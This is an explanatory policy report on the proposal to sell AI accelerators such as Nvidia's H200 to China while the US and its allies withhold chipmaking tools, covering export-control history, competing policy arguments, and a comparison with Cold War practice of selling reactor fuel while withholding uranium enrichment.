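# Selling AI chips to China while withholding the tools to make them

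## AI chips, the machines that make them, and how exports are controlled

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known accelerators, such as the H200, come from the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of both accelerators and the machines that make them. Some people now propose letting China buy finished accelerators while the United States and its allies keep denying it the machines, to try to keep it from making advanced chips itself. This report calls that policy the partial bargain. Its logic depends on who makes what in the supply chain and how much of that chain American law can reach.

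### From a design to a data centre

Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no factory. Its engineers lay out a chip's circuits with specialised software and send the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC does about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chip fabrication.

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on wafers, which are discs of silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, one machine deposits a film that may be only a few atoms thick, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that light alters. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the resist from a master plate called a photomask. Developing the resist removes parts of it, and an etching machine carves away the film where the resist is gone. Other machines shoot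 ions into the silicon to change how it conducts, wash the wafer and check it for errors. The finished wafer holds dozens of dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing.

Few firms sell these chipmaking tools, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment. ASML, of the Netherlands, dominates lithography. Tokyo Electron, of Japan, makes the machines that coat wafers with resist and develop it, along with etching and deposition tools. Of the three big American firms, Applied Materials is strong in deposition and ion implantation, Lam Research in etching and deposition, and KLA in inspection. In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) says these five firms hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market and that tools account for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab. McGuire worked on export controls in government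 before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, and he was asking Congress for stricter controls, so his forecasts call for more caution than his market-share figures.

An AI accelerator combines a logic die with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the die and limit how fast data reaches it. Epoch AI names three HBM producers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the die and the memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. It makes the die about 16 weeks before the accelerator ships and does the packaging about eight weeks before. HBM and packaging have been the bottlenecks. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the world's supply of each, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. A Chinese designer that can use neither TSMC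 nor imported HBM has to get its dies, memory and packaging from domestic suppliers.

The finished accelerators go into servers, and a data centre links thousands of them to work on one model. The speed of those links matters almost as much as the speed of the chips, which is why the first American export rules included it.

### Printing with light

How fine a pattern a lithography machine can print depends largely on the wavelength of its light. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, and pass the light through a film of water to sharpen the image. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine steers it with mirrors in a vacuum. To produce the light, a laser fires 50,000 times a second at falling droplets of molten tin and turns them into glowing plasma. According to McGuire,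 one machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Only ASML sells EUV machines. Even the newest fabs still print most layers of a chip with DUV.

The chip industry groups its manufacturing processes into generations, or nodes, with names such as 7nm and 5nm. The numbers once corresponded to a real dimension but no longer do. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) gives a more useful working definition, in which each new node fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as the last. Much of the gain from a new node is economic. Khan estimates that a country with access to the node before 5nm, but not to 5nm itself, would pay less than twice as much for its chips as a country at what was then the frontier. A country without access to 16nm or anything finer would pay about five times as much. The H200 is made on a TSMC process in the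 5nm family.

Chipmakers need EUV to mass-produce chips at 5nm and below. A fab can make 7nm chips without it by exposing the same layer several times with DUV. One DUV exposure cannot print lines as close together as a 7nm chip needs, so engineers split the pattern across two or more photomasks. The first exposure might print every second line, and the next one the lines in between.

This works, but every extra pass takes time on a lithography machine, and usually on etching and deposition machines too, so the same equipment finishes fewer wafers. Each pass must also align with the one before to within a few nanometres, and a miss can ruin the die. These losses compound. If, to use invented numbers, making a chip this way adds 30 passes and each spoils 1 percent of the dies, only about 74 percent (0.99^30) of the dies that would otherwise have worked survive. The share of dies that work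 is called the yield, and a low yield raises the cost of each working chip because the fab still pays to process the whole wafer.

*How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, by Bradford, Li and Waxman, recounts that Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, unveiled a 7nm chip in 2023. By then China had been without access to EUV for four years. In late 2025, McGuire doubted that Chinese fabs could make much more advanced chips without EUV, and expected very low yields if they did.

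### Licences, lists and thresholds

The United States controls exports through licences. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that have both civilian and military uses, and a company must apply for a licence to ship a listed good to a restricted destination. Much depends on the policy for reviewing applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Officials reviewing case by case have no default answer. Under the 2022 rules, they would weigh factors such as the type of technology, the customers and the firms' compliance plans, according to *BIS imposes significant new export controls on China regarding semiconductors and supercomputers*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

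Neither a presumption of denial nor case-by-case review dictates the outcome of a license application. Applications can still be approved under a presumption of denial, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) points out, and Khan wrote in 2021 that officials typically approved chipmaking equipment when they reviewed it case by case. The policy also affects how many applications are filed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, estimated that there would be 100 more applications a year.

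Some controls apply to specific buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations whose activities the US government considers contrary to its security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them, even with goods that other companies in the same country can buy without one. The first Trump administration relied on this method, listing the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018 and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, in 2020. It also listed Huawei in the same period. The Bureau can still license exports to listed companies, and between November 2020 and April 2021 it reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC, according to the Congressional Research Service.

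Other controls apply to the goods themselves, whoever the buyer is. The broad ones began in October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a single rule covering both chips and the tools to make them. A chip needed a licence if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Applications faced a presumption of denial, and *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the licence requirement as a ban in practice.

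Because a chip was controlled only if it met both conditions, Nvidia could keep selling by changing one of them. It slowed the links on its controlled models to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Bureau closed that route by adopting two new measures, which were a chip's total processing performance (its speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and the density of that performance on the silicon. Nvidia responded with another model, the H20. Since January 2026, the threshold for case-by-case review has combined total processing performance with memory bandwidth.

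Controls on tools began earlier and grew in layers. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, declined to renew ASML's licence to ship EUV machines to China, and no such machine has gone there since. From 2022 the United States went well beyond EUV. The target became any Chinese capacity to make advanced chips, which for logic means 16nm or 14nm and finer. McGuire describes how the American measures fit together:

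- No one may ship tools specific to advanced production from the United States to any fab in China.
- Fabs that already make advanced chips may not receive American tools of any sort, including old ones.
- Americans may not service the equipment in those fabs.
- Most Chinese toolmakers are on the Entity List, which cuts them off from American components.

Controls that covered only exports from the United States would achieve little, since TSMC makes its chips in Taiwan and ASML builds its machines in the Netherlands. The Bureau therefore also uses the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. In 2020 it applied the rule to chips made anywhere in the world for Huawei, and in 2022 to advanced chips bound for China generally, so Chinese designers of high-end accelerators could no longer have them made by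 TSMC.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the method to chipmaking tools. A foreign machine can fall under American law merely because it contains a chip, since the Bureau presumes that every chip was made with at least one American tool. But the Bureau exempted 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore mostly decide what ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell to China, and their rules still allow some DUV machines and most servicing.

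### A chip and a machine that makes chips

The chip controls and the tool controls were both meant to keep China from obtaining advanced chips. In September 2022, when only the chip restrictions were public, critics objected that banning Nvidia's sales would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had never managed to win. CSIS agreed with this reasoning and saw October's tool controls as the response, since Chinese designers might gain customers but no factory would be able to make their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also linked the two, calling indigenous production "another means to obtain" advanced chips.

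HBM is hard to classify under this scheme. In an H200 it is part of a finished product, but when it is sold separately, a Chinese firm can package it with its own logic die to make an accelerator that might not otherwise exist. The Bureau placed separately sold HBM under export controls in December 2024. A policy of selling products while withholding the means of producing them would have to treat separately sold HBM as one of those means.

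The difference is plainer between finished accelerators and tools. A shipment of 100,000 H200s adds only those 100,000 chips, some of which will fail, and newer models will outclass the rest. A tool can be used to make chips for as long as someone can keep it running. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies as large as the H200's. A fab that finished 5,000 such wafers a month, with half the dies working, would make 150,000 good dies a month, or 1.8 million a year, and could do the same the next year with the same machines. If its engineers raised the yield, it would make more without buying anything. Dies from a 7nm line would perform worse than an H200 and would still need memory and packaging, so this example is not a forecast of Chinese output, but it shows why a count of machines sold understates what the buyer has acquired.

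Toolmakers keep engineers on site to repair and adjust their machines, and McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines working without ASML's help. Khan, writing before the 2022 controls, thought that machines without foreign support might take years to fall into disrepair, although photoresist, which fabs use up as they make chips, would run short sooner. In either case, fabs that could no longer buy new machines would go on making chips with the ones they have until parts or servicing ran out, whereas a halt to US accelerator sales would leave China with the accelerators it already has and no more from that source.

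## The proposal to sell chips and withhold tools

The proposal is to sell China finished accelerators but not chipmaking tools, and it depends on doing both. If ASML and the American toolmakers kept equipping China's advanced fabs, China could buy foreign chips now while building its own supply for later.

Selling chips while withholding tools falls between full denial and full opening. Full denial, which means refusing both, was broadly the American aim from October 2022. Full opening, which means selling both, is close to what American firms could do before 2018. A Chinese company can also rent time on accelerators abroad, for example in Malaysia, so that the chips never enter China. Renting gives the supplier more control than selling, because a data centre can cut off a tenant within minutes, but a supplier cannot take back an H200 already sold to a buyer in Shenzhen.

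In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) brought much of this renting under its licensing system. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship controlled chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using rented chips to get around the limits on shipments.

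### Thompson's plan for Taiwan

The idea of selling chips and withholding tools predates the 2022 controls. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, argued that Washington should control tools first, because denying China chips while selling it the tools to make them would push it to produce its own. His example was the Chinese supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, he wrote, the builders used a Chinese design instead. TaihuLight became the fastest supercomputer in the world, and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel might have earned went to the Chinese chip industry. Flynn thought China might have used imported tools to make the replacement chips.

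*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) proposes that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands deny China any lithography machine able to make chips at 45nm or finer, a much wider ban than the one Washington adopted in 2022. The three countries would keep selling China chips for peaceful commercial use so that Chinese fabs could not win those orders, but would not sell chips for military use or surveillance.

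Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, proposed a similar policy in February 2025 because he was worried about a war over Taiwan. In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, he argues that China, which claims Taiwan, has a reason not to invade as long as it needs TSMC's fabs there, because an invasion would probably destroy them. But export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Chinese companies are learning to manage with chips from SMIC, while the American AI industry depends completely on TSMC. In Thompson's view, the United States has made China less dependent on Taiwan while becoming more dependent on it itself.

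He would therefore end the chip ban. Chinese companies, including Huawei, could have their chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best accelerators. Huawei would still give SMIC some work, but less of it, and less urgently because it would have an alternative. He would also close the loopholes in the tool controls, which he thought had mostly failed because China was such a large market for American toolmakers. SMIC's 7nm process ran almost entirely on Western equipment. He accepted that a stricter ban might help Chinese toolmakers in the long run.

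The rest of the plan is about American factories. Thompson wanted to subsidise plants for the older kinds of chips used in cars and refrigerators. He also wanted to rebuild Intel's manufacturing business by guaranteeing it orders from whichever company took over Intel's processor designs, and by subsidising Nvidia chips made there. Chinese dependence on Taiwan would give the United States time to do this.

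Thompson conceded that his plan would "unleash China in terms of AI" and gave two reasons for accepting that. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released excellent models despite the controls, which made him doubt that the United States could cut China off from AI. And if the controls worked, Beijing might see the United States about to gain a military lead with AI that ran on Taiwanese chips, and decide to attack sooner.

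The deterrent is weaker than it looks, though, because accelerators China had already bought would keep working after TSMC's fabs stopped. An invasion would cut off only China's future supply, and a large stockpile would delay the resulting shortage.

### Older chips, and Huawei's customers

The Trump administration has made a narrower case for selling. In July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the H20 a "deprecated chip" and said the country should not sell China its best. He wanted to sell the H20 to take market share from Huawei, according to both Lowe and Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). Thompson's plan would do nearly the opposite, because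 access to TSMC would give Huawei better chips to sell. Thompson himself called that a significant threat to Nvidia's dominance.

The same day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted to sell China "enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Rabello 2025, *Lutnick*). Chinese leaders found this insulting, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders*. Developers' dependence would come largely from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. They build whole AI systems around it, and moving to another company's chips takes work and reduces efficiency. Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, which makes the best case for sales before rejecting it, adds that Washington could then threaten to take CUDA away.

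Officials have been flexible about how old the chips must be. Lutnick described the H20 as roughly the fourth-best chip on offer. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* reports that China told its companies to stop buying the H20, and that some in the White House saw this as a win for Nvidia's Chinese rivals. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip.

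The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, would replace such judgements with a fixed delay. Its *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* proposes that American companies wait six or twelve months after releasing a chip before accepting Chinese orders for it, and never sell to organisations that threaten US security. Chip companies have enormous fixed costs, so sales to China would help pay for American research, and Chinese rivals would struggle to reach the same scale without those customers. ITIF admits that export policy cannot keep China dependent forever.

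Castro makes a similar case in *Letting US Companies Sell Second-Tier Chips to China Is the Right Move*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF affiliate. He argues that every dollar a Chinese company spends on Nvidia chips is one it does not spend on Huawei's. He also writes that Chinese data centres use only about 30 percent of their computing capacity, which is hard to reconcile with the large new orders he expects.

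Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) focuses more on countries outside China. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If a shortage of American chips led it to develop AI chips as good as Nvidia's, customers there might buy everything from Huawei.

The aims behind these proposals call for selling different chips. If the aim is revenue, the United States should sell as many chips as it can, and it hardly matters whether they replace Chinese ones. Locking in developers requires selling Nvidia chips in particular and keeping Huawei cut off from TSMC. If the aim is to deter an attack on Taiwan, the chips can be any company's, as long as TSMC makes them.

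The United States could also use chip sales to induce China to join an agreement on AI. It would then have to hold back some supply, since China has no reason to make concessions for chips it already gets. Thompson suggested using chip access in negotiations over a broader agreement, but he did not say what China should promise about AI.

### What has to be true

The full case for the partial bargain rests on four premises:

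1. Sales displace Chinese chips. The displacement rate is the share of imported chips that replace domestic ones. If China imports 100 chips and its fabs make 40 fewer as a result, the rate is 40 percent, and China still ends up with 60 more chips than it would have had.
2. The United States and its allies can withhold tools for long enough. If China could equip advanced fabs by itself within a few years, imported chips would merely tide it over.
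3. Dependence gives the United States leverage. Washington must be able to threaten to stop deliveries, and China must expect to lose more from that than from doing what Washington asks.
4. Beijing will accept being a buyer. It can stop Chinese companies from importing chips, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that it had restricted H200 imports by November 2026, when Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them.

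Not every aim requires all four conditions. Earning revenue requires only buyers whose government lets them buy. Thompson's plan requires all four, and the leverage must be strong enough to affect a decision about war.

The proposal's premises also conflict. If the tool controls keep SMIC from meeting existing demand, SMIC will sell every good die it makes no matter how many H200s China imports. The imports then add to China's total supply of AI chips. They reduce Chinese production only if Chinese chipmakers have spare capacity, or if lost sales lead them to build less capacity later.

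Gaining leverage over Beijing conflicts more directly with getting it to accept the chips. A threat to stop deliveries works only if stopping them would hurt China, and the more it would hurt, the more reason Beijing has to avoid depending on them. Culpium doubts that Beijing would accept such dependence for long. China was spending heavily on chipmaking long before the controls, and in 25 years of covering the industry the newsletter's author has never seen a foreign company gain an unassailable position in the Chinese market.

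### The case for denying chips first

Many opponents of the proposal think it is more urgent to withhold chips than tools. Slotkin (2025), a Democratic senator, wrote to Lutnick that every chip sold to China narrows the gap between the US and Chinese militaries, and compared the H20 sales to giving the Soviet Union nuclear material during the Cold War. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that even the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce.

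Much of this disagreement is about timing. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, contrasts Thompson with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In January 2025 Amodei suggested that extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and give whichever country had it a large military advantage. On that forecast, the number of AI chips China has in those years matters most. A Chinese company might copy a leading model, but it would still need many chips to run it at scale. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips, never money.

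ICLE argues that if AI takes ten years or more to have such effects, China will probably have learned to make advanced chips by then, and the ban on sales will have cost Nvidia revenue and sped up that learning. Tools matter more over that period because a fab can use them for years.

The years Amodei named have now arrived, and AI models are far more capable than when Thompson wrote, so any extra computing power China gets is worth more. The amounts could also be large. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, calls the H200 a significant step up from what China can obtain at home. It estimates that the January 2026 rule would allow China to receive 900,000 H200s or their equivalent. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that this amount would significantly increase China's AI capabilities.

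Many people who oppose chip sales also support the tool controls. The case for selling chips therefore has to rest on what the sales themselves would achieve, not on the reasons for withholding tools.

### Where a chip ends and a tool begins

Some goods and services are neither finished accelerators nor chipmaking tools. One way to classify them is to ask whether buying them this year would let China make more advanced chips next year.

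High-bandwidth memory sold separately falls between chips and tools, because a Chinese designer can package it with its own dies. Each stack goes into only one accelerator, so a supplier can limit the effect by limiting the number of stacks, which is impossible with an etching machine. Still, Thompson points out that memory bandwidth often limits AI chips more than processing speed does, especially when they run existing models. Imported memory would therefore let Huawei improve its chips without better tools.

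Foundry access means letting a Chinese company send its designs to TSMC. Thompson's plan treats this much like selling finished chips, because no machine reaches a Chinese fab and SMIC loses orders. But Huawei would gain revenue, experience in designing for the best processes, and more users for its software. American rules have moved away from Thompson's plan. TSMC and other fabs must presume that an advanced logic chip falls under the controls unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to show this, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is headquartered.

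Design software belongs with the tools, since engineers can use it to design many chips. The Trump administration began requiring a licence to export it to China in May 2025 but lifted the restriction in July, according to ITIF. Chinese designers who have the software but cannot use TSMC will design chips for SMIC to make, which helps the industry that the tool controls are meant to hold back.

Spare parts and servicing probably matter most, because China already owns many foreign machines that depend on them. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would target both. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that it would give the US government 150 days to assess whether allies had adopted comparable controls on selling and servicing tools. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment. According to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口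 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), the bill would also cover parts and maintenance for machines that ASML has already delivered.

The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. The prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). In early December the bill was still a proposal. For now, the allies withhold some tools but continue to maintain many of the others, which falls well short of the partial bargain.

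AI accelerators can also help make chips. Before a fab prints a pattern, engineers calculate how to adjust the photomask so that the pattern comes out correctly on the wafer. Nvidia's cuLitho software uses the company's chips to speed up this calculation. Culpium expects Chinese companies to use Nvidia's accelerators to design and manufacture replacements for them. A ban on tools cannot prevent this, and a licence condition against it would be hard to enforce inside a Chinese data centre.

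### Who profits from each control

Nvidia has the most to gain from the partial bargain. It would earn money in China while the tool controls held back SMIC, which makes Huawei's competing chips. Castro reports that in July 2025 Nvidia expected $15 billion from China in the second half of that year. Actual sales under licence have been smaller. AsiaOne reports $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended in late October 2026, all from the generation of chips that includes the H200. Thompson's version would suit Nvidia less, because TSMC would make Huawei's chips again. TSMC would gain under either version, because it would make the chips for both.

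Toolmakers would bear most of the cost. 快科技 puts China's share of ASML's revenue this year at about 20 percent, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the bill puts up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk. ASML argues that a stricter ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking. ASML has an interest in saying so, but Thompson, who wants the ban, acknowledges the same risk.

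Khan and Flynn thought toolmakers would lose little in the long run. The world would need just as many chips, so fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would buy the machines that Chinese fabs could not. ICLE cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that American toolmakers' first two years under the controls were among their best ever. But toolmakers still sold a great deal to China in that period (it accounted for 29 percent of ASML's sales in 2023), so those years are weak evidence of what a complete ban would cost them.

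Cloud companies' interests differ. American ones compete with Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips, so a ban on sales to China leaves more for the American companies. Alibaba and Tencent, which run large cloud businesses in China, want to buy. Data centres in third countries gain customers when Chinese companies cannot get enough chips at home, and the November 2026 rule threatens that business. Data centres already providing Chinese companies with computing power above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

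### What China would promise in return

The United States has asked for several things in return for chip sales, but none of them was a commitment from China about AI. Lutnick linked the renewed H20 sales to a deal on rare-earth magnets, according to Trivium China's *Trump administration explains U-turn on H20 chip sales to China* (2025). The US government also demanded 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from the H20 sales, and it imposed a 25 percent tariff on H200 chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, which CNAS describes as effectively an export fee.

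The security conditions for H200 licences, which BIS set out in January 2026, apply to companies. The applicant must show that the sale will not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. When asked at a hearing in February whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on how they use the chips, Lutnick deferred to Trump, BNN Bloomberg reports.

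A true bargain would ask the Chinese government for commitments. The government might agree to keep the chips out of military projects, report its largest AI training runs and let inspectors check the data centres that hold the chips. It might also agree to limit its advanced fabs, but that would be much harder to accept because it would give up the means to replace the chips if deliveries stopped.

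In exchange, the United States would have to promise China a reliable supply, but its recent record would not reassure a buyer. According to ITIF, Washington banned the H20 in April 2025, reversed the ban in July and began issuing licences only in August, after Nvidia had agreed to share its revenue.

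## How nuclear suppliers sold reactor fuel and withheld enrichment

Since the 1950s, nuclear exporters have followed a policy much like the partial bargain. They sell reactors and the enriched uranium that fuels them, but mostly refuse to sell enrichment plants. About 30 countries run nuclear power reactors today, and more than half have no enrichment plant. A few of these renounced enrichment in writing, and many never had much reason to want it. Other countries built their own plants after suppliers turned them down.

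### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. Modern plants enrich uranium in gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge splits its input into one stream with slightly more uranium-235 and another with slightly less. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Reducing Russian Involvement in Western Nuclear Power Markets* explains that a plant can link thousands of centrifuges in different ways, depending on the enrichment level its owner wants.

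The same machines can therefore make reactor fuel or bomb material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Stemming the Spread of Enrichment Technology* treats any country with an enrichment plant, even one built for peaceful purposes, as having ready access to the means of making weapons. Producing bomb material is the most difficult step in building a bomb, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms inside reactors. Reprocessing plants can extract it from spent fuel, so suppliers have restricted reprocessing too.

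Enriching uranium for reactor fuel removes most of the atoms that would have to be removed to make bomb material. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach the 4 percent uranium-235 used in reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238. To go from there to the 90 percent used in bombs, it has to remove only about 167 more.

Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). If the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, producing a kilogram of fuel enriched to 4 percent takes about 5.3 SWU, and a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent takes about 193. A large reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, which takes about 106,000 SWU to enrich. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, assumes a first bomb could take 25 kilograms of uranium-235. About 28 kilograms of 90 percent uranium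 contains that much and takes about 5,400 SWU to produce. A plant just big enough to fuel one reactor could therefore make material for about 20 bombs a year if its owner rearranged it.

A country that only buys reactor fuel receives uranium that cannot explode, and without centrifuges it cannot enrich that uranium further.

### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 does not mention uranium enrichment, though many people assume it bars most countries from enriching. Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Parties must exercise that right in line with Articles I and II, which forbid spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IV also commits them to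 facilitate the fullest possible exchange of nuclear equipment and information for peaceful use.

Governments read Article IV differently. Iran Daily's *International agreements as* presents it as explicitly recognizing a right to peaceful nuclear technology. A US statement to a treaty conference, published as New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV*, stresses the conformity requirement and calls some countries' complaints about lost access to technology spurious. The exchange clause does not name any item that a supplier must sell, so an exporter can refuse to sell centrifuges without plainly breaking the treaty. A buyer that builds its own centrifuges under inspection does not break the treaty either.

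*More on Centrifuge History* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes research by the historian John Krige showing that American and British officials privately discussed centrifuges while the treaty was being negotiated. The British worried that a future weapons programme would use them. The Americans were less concerned because they thought secrecy and export controls would contain the technology, and they feared that reopening the text would delay the treaty for years. The British, who hoped to make money from centrifuges, did not pursue the matter. Suppliers' decisions therefore left some countries able to buy fuel but not enrichment plants, and each supplier could change its decision.

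### Cheap American uranium

The United States first tried to keep all its nuclear technology secret. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off even Britain, its wartime partner, which then built its own bomb and its own enrichment plant. In 1953 President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech offered other countries help with civilian nuclear energy. American companies could now export reactors and fuel, subject to inspection, but enrichment technology stayed secret. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), gives two reasons for withholding it. An enrichment plant could give its owner direct access to bomb material. It would also end the owner's dependence on American fuel, and Washington was counting on that dependence to make its controls work.

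In 1955, soon after the policy began, France proposed building an enrichment plant with the five neighbours that would join it in founding the European Economic Community. Deschamps's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant* gives an estimated cost of 50 billion francs and a construction time of five to seven years. In February 1956 Eisenhower announced that the United States would sell or lease 20 tonnes of enriched uranium. The American price was less than half what the European plant's output would have cost. Within five weeks Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian who led the negotiations, conceded that the offer made the plant less important. By May 1957 only France still wanted to start building immediately.

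Deschamps writes that Eisenhower was determined to dissuade the six countries, especially France, from building the plant. Washington had other motives too. It had more enrichment capacity than its weapons programme needed, and it wanted European countries to integrate. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Paris, April 28, 1956*, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission privately told Jean Monnet, a leading campaigner for integration, that Washington would set aside material for Euratom, the planned European nuclear organisation.

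Krige has made the fullest study of these motives. His article *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon* describes how the State Department used American dominance in the field to divert French and German resources into civilian nuclear power. His 2016 book, *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe*, argues that sharing some technology while denying the rest gave Washington more influence than isolating a country would have. The reviewers in *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 9-19* (Nuti, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2017) admired the research but doubted how much the policy achieved. One of them, Alex Wellerstein, thought the book mainly showed the limits of such influence, because European governments understood what Washington was doing and adjusted to it.

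The results in the 1950s varied with what each government wanted. France's five partners in Euratom wanted electricity at a reasonable price and bought American uranium. The ceiling on American supplies to Euratom rose from 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 in 1958 to 215,000 by 1973, when the U.S. Congress was considering a request for 368,000 more. Because France wanted independence and, increasingly, weapons, it began building its own enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in 1960, despite strong American opposition. It used uranium from the plant in its first hydrogen bomb in 1968.

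### The centrifuge escapes

Early enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. They were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, which made them too expensive for most countries and hard to hide. Centrifuge plants could be much smaller and use about 90 percent less electricity.

Washington tried to stop the spread of gas centrifuges before they worked well. The National Security Archive reports that Brazil tried to buy some from a West German company in 1954, but the American occupation authorities refused. In 1960, American officials studied how long various countries would need to build a centrifuge plant. They estimated that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, would need about eight years and help from a more advanced country, according to the Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern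 over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. They recommended secrecy, and the United States persuaded Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research.

By then much of the knowledge was already public. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had developed centrifuges as a captive in the Soviet Union, left in 1956 and joined a German company. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, he realised at a 1957 conference how advanced his Soviet team's designs were, and patented the centrifuge. He also shared the basics with researchers in several countries.

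In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty to enrich uranium together, which led to the company Urenco. They wanted a commercial supply independent of the United States. *Spinning into Europe* (2002) argues that Britain also used the project to weaken France's leading role in Europe while trying to join the Common Market.

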